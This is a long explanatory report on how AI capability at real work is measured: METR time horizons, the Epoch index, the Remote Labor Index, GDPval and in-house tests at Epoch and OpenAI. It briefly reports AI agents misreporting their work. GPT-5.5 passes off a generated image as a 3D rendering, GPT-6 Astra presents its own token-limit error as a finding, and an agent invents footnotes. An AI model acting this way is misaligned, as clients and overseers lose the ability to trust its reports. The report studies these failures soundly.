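A model that learns from scored attempts does best on short tasks with quick answers, so one way to measure its progress is by how long a task can get before the model starts to fail. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley that tests AI systems, calls this measure the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

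Measuring tasks by how long they take people makes it possible to compare very different models. A test that was hard for a 2019 model is trivial now, and it can't distinguish between two models that both score 100%. Task length has no such ceiling. A two-hour horizon means that a model can finish tasks that take people about two hours, though it is often misread as the time the model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

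### From timed professionals to one number

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules only from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

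METR first hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used its researchers' estimates.

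Each model then attempts each task about eight times, as an agent with tools, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which relates the chance of success p to the logarithm of the task's length t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The fitting program finds the values of h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

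Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of four task lengths. The best fit is h = 2 hours and β = 1.02.

| Task length | Successes in 20 attempts | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 | 90% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 13 | 65% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 35% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 10% | 11% |

None of these tasks takes two hours, so the horizon comes from the curve, not from any single result. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. METR's research note on its statistical assumptions (2026) gives the formula as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For this model, the 80% horizon is 31 minutes and the 99% horizon is 80 seconds. The 99% figure is unreliable because the model never attempted a task that short. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

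### From two seconds to 27 hours

When the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) came out in March 2025, the best model's horizon was a little under an hour. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 50 minutes by the time of AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a co-author of the paper.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
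| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Best public models | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons up to early 2025 and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The most recent models were already above the line.

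METR was also running out of hard tasks. In January 2026, it released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On this version, the length of task AI could finish doubled about every four months. But when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that even with the larger set, any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

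On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), which reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours in about 20 months takes five doublings, or one every four months. This is close to METR's figure, even though the first and last measurements used different tasks.

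A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, compared with just over threefold at the older pace. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the January update, expected the faster pace to end in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning would soon use too much of companies' compute to keep growing so quickly, which is much the same reason Ord gave. The November results show no slowdown yet. Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but all three mainly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

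### When the trend would reach a month or a year

If the trend continues from 27 hours, the time horizon will reach a work month (167 hours) after 2.6 doublings and a work year (2,000 hours) after 6.2. Multiplying each number of doublings by the doubling time gives the wait.

| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 9 months, around September 2027 | 18 months, around mid-2028 |
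| Work year (2,000 hours) | 22 months, around autumn 2028 | 43 months, around mid-2030 |

Kwa and colleagues chose a month because new employees start to be useful after about that long, once they have learned how the company works. In 2025, their central estimate for when AI would reach a one-month horizon was mid-2029. Progress since then has been fast enough that even the slower pace now gives a date a year earlier.

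A year-long task is also different from a year of ordinary work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one. Most of an accountant's year is spent on tasks that take hours or days, so a system with a horizon far below 2,000 hours, about a working year, could do nearly all of them. A research program, where each result determines the next experiment, is closer to what METR means by a long task.

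For the dates to say anything about knowledge workers, all of the following would have to be true:

- Horizons keep doubling at something like the measured pace.
- The time a person needs remains a good guide to how hard a task is for AI. None of the tasks in the older set took more than 30 hours, and on freelance projects human time doesn't predict success.
- The starting figure of 27 hours is roughly right.
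- Progress on checkable software tasks carries over to other knowledge work.
- Employers can use a system that fails half the time, or reliability improves along with length.

The measurements so far don't show whether the pace will last. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The curves matched past results equally well but gave very different forecasts. In response to similar doubts, METR says that steady doubling fit the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It didn't fit a curve that levels off, because nobody can estimate the height of a plateau before growth starts to slow. *The Customer Is the Builder (2026)* extends the trend to tasks that take a month or a year of work, but warns that its dates are not a forecast of when agents will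 replace software products.

Such horizons will also get harder to measure. Two timed attempts at each of 50 month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours of professional work, which is more than eight years of one person's time, and the same number of attempts at year-long tasks would take 100 years.

### Software tasks and other work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model can draft a legal brief that would take a person 27 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from other benchmarks, which covered areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons in the other areas also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed a great deal. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of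 magnitude.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. In a reply about areas outside software, the Transformer critic says that many of the human times are guesses and that AI companies train heavily for all of these tests. Benchmarks with the same flaws would be expected to agree with each other. These flaws are a good reason to doubt estimates of how fast horizons grow outside software, and METR itself says its data for many of these benchmarks are less robust.

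How fast horizons double in a profession matters more than how far they now trail those in software. If they were 30 times shorter than in software but doubled just as fast, the profession would stay about 18 months behind. If they doubled every seven months instead, it would start almost three years behind and fall further back.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. The instructions are complete, the task needs no knowledge of the company, and a program can score the result. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source programs, horizons doubled faster than on METR's tasks, about every 70 days, though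 this may be partly because the time estimates for the easiest problems were too low.

These checks support the trend in task length more than the absolute lengths, and they cover only software tasks. METR's new tests include some work that requires judgment, and models did much worse on it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

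Experience on the job greatly affects how long a task takes. When METR asked outside contractors to make fixes to its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio applied to the new tasks, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to about 1.5 to 5.5 hours of an experienced employee's work. Most knowledge workers are like the maintainers, because they already know their clients, files and colleagues.

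*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does work assigned by their own staff. Naam calculates that, for the same models at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. He did not have METR measurements for this comparison, so he estimated them from the models' scores on a broader index of ability. Some of the real assignments may also be impossible to complete as written. If 15% were, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Neither problem seems likely to account for a factor of 33, so the comparison is good evidence that METR-style horizons are much too long for real work, even at AI companies.

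### How far off the hours could be

In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. METR found that one person's time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and an expert's estimate within a factor of four. When task times are noisy, the longest are more likely to be overestimates, which would make the best models look better than they are.

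In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (November 2026) reanalyzed the data to see how much this matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts that people failed, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

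The doubling time is more robust because an error that changes every task's length by the same factor doesn't affect it. If every task took half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would halve, and the line on the chart would move down without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the 27-hour figure would move all the fast-pace dates by only about four months. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

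The choice of tasks can matter as much as the timing. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the model was just very good at a few of them.

Better results on short tasks can also lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on these easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

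Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), questioned whether each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the rise from GPT-4's four-minute horizon less impressive than it looks, but it doesn't weaken the more recent part of the trend, because all the leading models since early 2025 have been beyond the flat part of the curve.

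### Success half the time

A 50% success rate is too low for work such as preparing tax returns. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, with almost the same doubling time (204 days). If the 80% horizon is now a fifth of the 50% horizon of 27 hours, at the current pace it would reach a work month around May 2028, about eight months after the 50% horizon.

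Because the 50% and 80% time horizons follow similar trends, METR argues that horizons at higher reliability are probably growing in the same way. But METR (2026) acknowledges that the two figures are not fully independent. Both come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

A model that succeeds half the time overall can also be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the reliable third could safely hand those over, but identifying them takes some testing, since a time horizon doesn't show which tasks they are.

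People also fail many of these tasks. Of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the original set, 286 (51%) succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a different measure, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR hired. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and the paper forecast that it would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. The comparison is fairer to the models, but the people were outsiders working on unfamiliar problems, and they failed far more often than someone experienced in the work would, such as an accountant who has prepared the same client's return for ten years.

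### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the problem of units

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it covers more kinds of ability than METR's tasks do. Epoch AI fits the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

to the results of many models. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The fitting program estimates all three together, so a model can receive a score without having taken every test. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and an α of 0.1. A model rated 160 would score 50% on it, and one rated 174 would score 80%.

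The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. GPT-5 scores 150, so the leading models gained 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR report on Anthropic, whose models have improved on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

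"Twice as fast" has a clear meaning only if a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI ability has this property. Under the Epoch index's formula, a rise from 50% to 73% on any benchmark equals a rise from 73% to 88%. Epoch chose that formula because it is conventional, and Lewis says others fit the data just as well. Researchers also design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a steady rise could partly reflect how they choose their tests.

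Time horizons have the same problem, and it is easier to see there. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added seven hours to a horizon of less than five, which was more than all earlier progress combined when measured in hours, but about a tenth of the progress since GPT-2 when measured in doublings. Lewis thinks the steep curve of the METR chart and the nearly straight line of the Epoch index are essentially the same picture on two scales, and that neither measures ability itself. Still, a model that scores higher on either is probably better.

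A forecast depends heavily on the choice of scale. From February to November 2026, the longest horizon rose by 15 hours, from 12 to 27. Adding 15 hours every nine months would take seven years to reach a work month, while doubling every 3.6 months would take nine months. METR has good reason to prefer doublings, because they have described the past much better. Lewis's argument doesn't rule out extending a pattern that has held for seven years, but the pattern predicts only success on tasks like METR's. An hour in METR's measurements is an hour of a contractor's time on a well-specified software problem, and no formula converts it into an hour of an accountant's or a research manager's time.

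## How AI performs on real paid work

Researchers have also tested AI directly on the kinds of work that clients and employers pay for. The best scores on these tests range from about 16% to more than 80%, mostly because the tests differ in their tasks and in how strict their grading is.

### Freelance projects that somebody had paid for

To build the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues bought past work from freelancers. They recruited 358 people on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours there, and paid about $41 for each sample. These freelancers supplied 550 projects. After discarding the unsuitable ones and adding some work from other sources, the researchers had 240. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The average project originally took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians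 are only 11.5 hours and $200 because a few large projects raise the averages.

In one project, the client wants a 60-second cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover. In another, the client supplies a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wants a clean floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of earbuds with five animations of their features.

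The researchers left out physical work, projects that involve talking to the client, and work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking. They also left out work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that this last rule tilts the index towards design, video and audio. The index therefore covers little of what accountants and lawyers do and omits some of the programming that AI does best.

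Trained evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. Three evaluators judge each project by majority vote, and they agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but an AI's design could satisfy a checklist and still look amateurish.

In Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, published in October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). The paper attributes 45.6% of the failures to poor quality and 35.7% to missing or unfinished parts, with some projects failing for more than one reason. The few successes mostly involved sound effects, separating vocals from music, logos, advertisements, written reports and data retrieval.

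### From six projects to 38

By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
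| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three systems also ran under much better conditions. In the original tests, agents had one hour and $30 of computing per project, on machines that lacked much of the relevant software. The newer agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when they needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. Their budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Each also worked with a critic, a second agent that opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own output.

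It's hard to tell how much of the rise came from the models and how much from these changes. The Center and Scale AI had already extended the time limit and installed more software when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, and it scored only about 4%, so those two changes weren't enough on their own to produce the rise. Nobody has published a score for an older model working with the critic. Among the three newest systems, which all had a critic, Fable 5 scored two and a half times as high as GPT-5.5. That difference comes mostly from the models, unless the larger budget mattered a great deal.

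Fable 5 may not yet be cheaper than hiring a freelancer. Each attempt costs up to $150 in computing and 15.8% of attempts succeed, so each acceptable project costs up to about $950, compared with $633 for the average freelancer. Falling prices could close this gap within a year, but the client would still have to work out which deliveries, about one in six, are acceptable.

The Center also found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that had taken freelancers longer, whereas METR's method assumes that they fall. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe a piece of music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A forecast that AI will handle month-long software projects by some date therefore can't be extended to freelance work in general.

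### How soon most projects could pass

Odds, the number of successes per failure, are easier to extrapolate than percentages, which tend to move slowly near zero and can't go past 100. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% took the odds from one success per 39 failures to one per 5.3. That is a 7.3-fold increase in a little over eight months, or a doubling about every 2.9 months.

To reach an automation rate of 50%, or one success per failure, the odds of success would have to rise another 5.3-fold. That takes 2.4 doublings, or about 7 months from July 2026. To reach 90%, or nine successes per failure, the odds would have to rise 48-fold, which takes 5.6 doublings, or about 16 months from the same date.

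These dates rest on two data points, one of which is a count of six projects. The table shows how the dates would change if Manus had passed two more projects, or if the better working conditions alone had doubled the odds of passing. The doubling is illustrative, since nobody has measured the effect of those conditions.

| Assumption | 50% of projects | 90% of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Odds keep rising at the measured rate | February 2027 | November 2027 |
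| Manus had passed eight projects instead of six | March 2027 | February 2028 |
| Better working conditions doubled the odds | June 2027 | August 2028 |

All three rows assume that the remaining projects differ only in degree from the ones AI can already do. If a fifth of them need something models can't do at all, such as hearing precisely which notes an instrument is playing, the rate will stall near 80% until somebody fixes that weakness. A second freelancer working from the same brief would presumably also fail to match the original sometimes, so even a very good system may never get close to 100%.

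The 50% dates deserve some weight, and the 90% dates very little.

### The faked bathroom

A client asked for a rendering of a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 instead used an image generator to make a good-looking picture. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so a client who relied on the picture would have paid for a design that GPT-5.5 hadn't modeled.

People caught the fake by opening the 3D file. This inspection is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it with an agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. They set the agent's strictness so that its overall pass rate on four earlier systems matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then tried it on two models that hadn't been used to set the strictness.

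| Model | Pass rate from human judges | Pass rate from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help compare two systems, but an employer can't use it to determine whether either is good enough. The Center says this is because checking a 3D model takes the same skill with professional software that the agents lack when they try to make one.

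A developer who used such a judge to score attempts in reinforcement learning would be rewarding fakes.

### Why GDPval's scores are so much higher

AI looks far more capable on OpenAI's GDPval, in which professionals compare its work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, from the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes a task in which the model acts as a police firearms coordinator and writes a report to the chief about buying new rifles. In other tasks, it prepares a price quote for medical equipment or answers a question from a member of the public about a government savings plan.

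By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied on 74% of tasks (60% wins, 14% ties), up from 47.6% for the best model in the original study. Brand and Burnham suspected that Claude Opus 4.6 would do better. In the same month, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%.

Differences in length may not explain why AI does worse on the freelance projects, which take 29 hours on average, than on GDPval's tasks, which take 7. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the data company Mercor, consists of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take an expert only about two hours, yet the best score in February was 30%.

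| Test | Average human time | Files supplied | Usual output | Judge | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Only what the task needs | Documents and spreadsheets | Professionals | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Much more than the task needs | Short written answers | AI with a checklist | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Only what the project needs | Designs, video, audio, 3D models | Trained evaluators | 4% |

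In APEX-Agents, the model has to find the right documents in a file system that also holds duplicates, half-finished projects and other clients' papers, whereas each GDPval task comes with an organized set of files. This probably explains part of the difference in results. Mercor's experts also revised the APEX-Agents tasks to make them harder for AI, which may have made the tasks less typical of the job.

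Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, also object that GDPval gives the AI neatly prepared material. In GDPval's reporter task, the AI edits that material into one article. In JobBench's, it has to compare several years of water-quality data with federal guidance and work out which communities exceeded the limits before writing. The best system they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9%. The grading is also harsher, because a model gets credit for a conclusion only if every step leading to it is right. An AI does the grading, and Li and colleagues checked it against a stronger AI, which gave almost the same scores. That agreement is not very reassuring after the trouble with the freelance projects, though a number in a report is easier to check than the geometry of a ring.

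The software that the work requires is a better explanation for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index than untidy files or vague briefs. A model can produce a spreadsheet or a report by writing code, but a good animation usually requires somebody to open a program, look at the result and adjust it many times. Some standard programs, including Photoshop, didn't run on the agents' Linux machines, so the agents had to use weaker substitutes. Untidy files can't explain the scores, because here too the agent gets only what it needs. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* blames vague briefs, but Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the job.

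GDPval and APEX-Agents are more relevant to an accountant, and the freelance projects are more relevant to an animator. None of these tests lets the AI ask a question, while a person would usually check what the client meant.

Whether AI can do a job also depends on how good the work has to be. MIT research reported by Fortune (2026) graded AI's work on a scale where 7 meant minimally sufficient and 9 meant superior. In late 2025, models reached a 7 on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of reaching a 9 never rose above 50%, however long the task. A law firm and a client in a hurry could look at these results and disagree about whether AI can do the work.

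GDPval's judges only pick the piece of work they prefer, and Brand and Burnham note that OpenAI hasn't explained how it gets them to judge as a paying customer would rather than reward a polished appearance. About 5% of the tasks have also become easier over time. One requires a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model can now write by looking up what happened.

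### Epoch AI's own jobs

Employees know things that aren't in any brief, such as what their manager disliked about the last report. To test AI on work that depends on such knowledge, an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand over three of his own tasks in February 2026, and Epoch AI published the results. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that the researcher would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, copied an article into the newsletter's publishing system but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

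Epoch ran a larger test in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no help. Staff graded the work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's.

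Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. That figure overstates how much work they would save. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The requirements that a model meets also tend to be the easier ones, and someone has to find the failures, which can mean checking the whole piece.

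GPT-6 Astra made a serious mistake while running a small experiment on other AI models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and it then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the final report would have had no reason to doubt it. Fable 5.1's failure in graphic design was easier to spot. The model had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart with far too much on it.

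People hand a task to a model once the model scores close enough to 100% that checking its work takes little effort. Fable 5.1 usually gets basic charts right the first time, so Epoch has already partly automated them, and Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test. If they keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average score will understate progress.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but neither met the standard for an employee on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Much the same overconfidence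 led the Center for AI Safety to add a critic.

The 17-point gap between the two models is surprising, because they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some of the gap could be luck, since with only 11 tasks, a model that goes from 40% to 95% on one task raises its average by five points. Even so, an employer choosing between the two would learn more from trying them on a dozen of its own tasks than from comparing their scores on a general index.

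### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI can measure how often agents succeed at the work its staff actually give them, which outsiders can't. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without any help, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

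Much of these agents' work is programming, and the company that builds the models also writes the tasks. Few office workers' agents would have these advantages. The agents still fail more than half the time on assignments of a few hours, far short of METR's 27-hour horizon. This is probably because real assignments depend on colleagues' earlier decisions and on what the researcher wanted but didn't write down.

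The odds of success rose 2.9-fold in those seven months, doubling about every four and a half months. That's noticeably slower than on the freelance projects, but the two rates aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. As the agents improve, researchers probably trust them with harder tasks, which makes the success rate rise more slowly than the agents' ability. The success rate could also rise faster than ability, if researchers have learned which tasks aren't worth trying.

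A success rate of 46% is evidently enough to make the agents worth using. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A researcher who can quickly recognize a bad result loses little when an agent fails, and can run it again or do the task by hand.

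## What AI systems still lack as workers

AI systems that can prove theorems still fail at many assignments that a junior employee would finish. Critics point to five missing abilities: working reliably, judging well when feedback is slow, learning on the job, using unwritten knowledge, and learning from few examples. They are listed by the strength of current evidence that each is an obstacle to knowledge work, strongest first.

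### Reliability

A long assignment gives a worker many chances to make a mistake that ruins it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Forethought's version of the paper gives one reason: a task is a series of steps, and any of them could end the attempt. The success rate then falls with length in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

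S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as its half-life. An agent with a 27-hour horizon, the longest METR has reported, would succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of up to 8.7 hours, at least 99% of the time on tasks of up to 23 minutes, and 25% of the time on a 54-hour task.

*Agent economics* uses this model to argue that cheaper computing won't make long tasks worth giving to agents, and that only a longer half-life would help much. If an employer reruns every failed attempt, a task four half-lives long takes 16 attempts on average, and one ten half-lives long takes 1,024.

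A constant failure rate doesn't fit the data very well. It implies that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it was between a sixth and a quarter. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones, even though they contain 15 times as many minutes in which to fail.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the assumption. A new analysis of METR's data had added a second adjustable number, k:

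S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the original formula. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. Newer models failed less often at every point in a task, but k hardly changed. The table shows how much k matters when the 50% horizon is fixed at 27 hours.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People's value (k = 0.37) |
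|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 91% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 81% | 72% | 64% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 167 hours (a work month) | 1% | 13% | 26% |

The revised formula predicts higher success rates on very long tasks. A task four half-lives long would take about five attempts instead of 16, which weakens the argument in *Agent economics*. But the formula predicts lower success rates on short tasks. The same agent would reach 80% success only on tasks of up to 4.1 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to 84 seconds.

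The failure rate may fall because agents can do some kinds of task and not others, as METR found with GPT-5, rather than because they become more careful as they work. The curve is based only on whether attempts succeeded, not when they failed, so it would look similar in either case.

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the revised formula does, and according to Ord it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. There isn't enough data to tell which is right, so nobody knows how long a task an employer could give an agent and still expect it to succeed 99 times in 100. Agents may also be improving more slowly at real work than at METR's tasks. Naam finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much less between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

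Agents also make mistakes on tasks that take a person about a minute. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar versions, and each model answered every question six times without tools. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of getting 16 answers right in a row, four for each version in a group, averaged 86%.

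People would struggle with that standard too. When four people tried one question from each group, they answered correctly 91% of the time, but all four were right on only 63% of the questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the models' error rates on ordinary easy questions are probably lower.

The errors tend to repeat, which is more worrying than their number. If GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right 97.8% of the time, made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers right in a row about 70% of the time. It did so 92% of the time, because it got most questions right every time and a few wrong every time. Running the model again wouldn't fix those few, and asking a different model might not either. In one group of questions about spatial positions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

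Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly through misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Longer thinking raised the consistency score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. This weakness affects an agent that reads scanned receipts or checks a building plan much more than one that reads an accountant's database.

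### Judgment when feedback is slow

Developers have little to train models on when results are slow or disputed, so models should be weakest at the decisions a research manager makes. METR's tests from November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, support this. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations of AI systems useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

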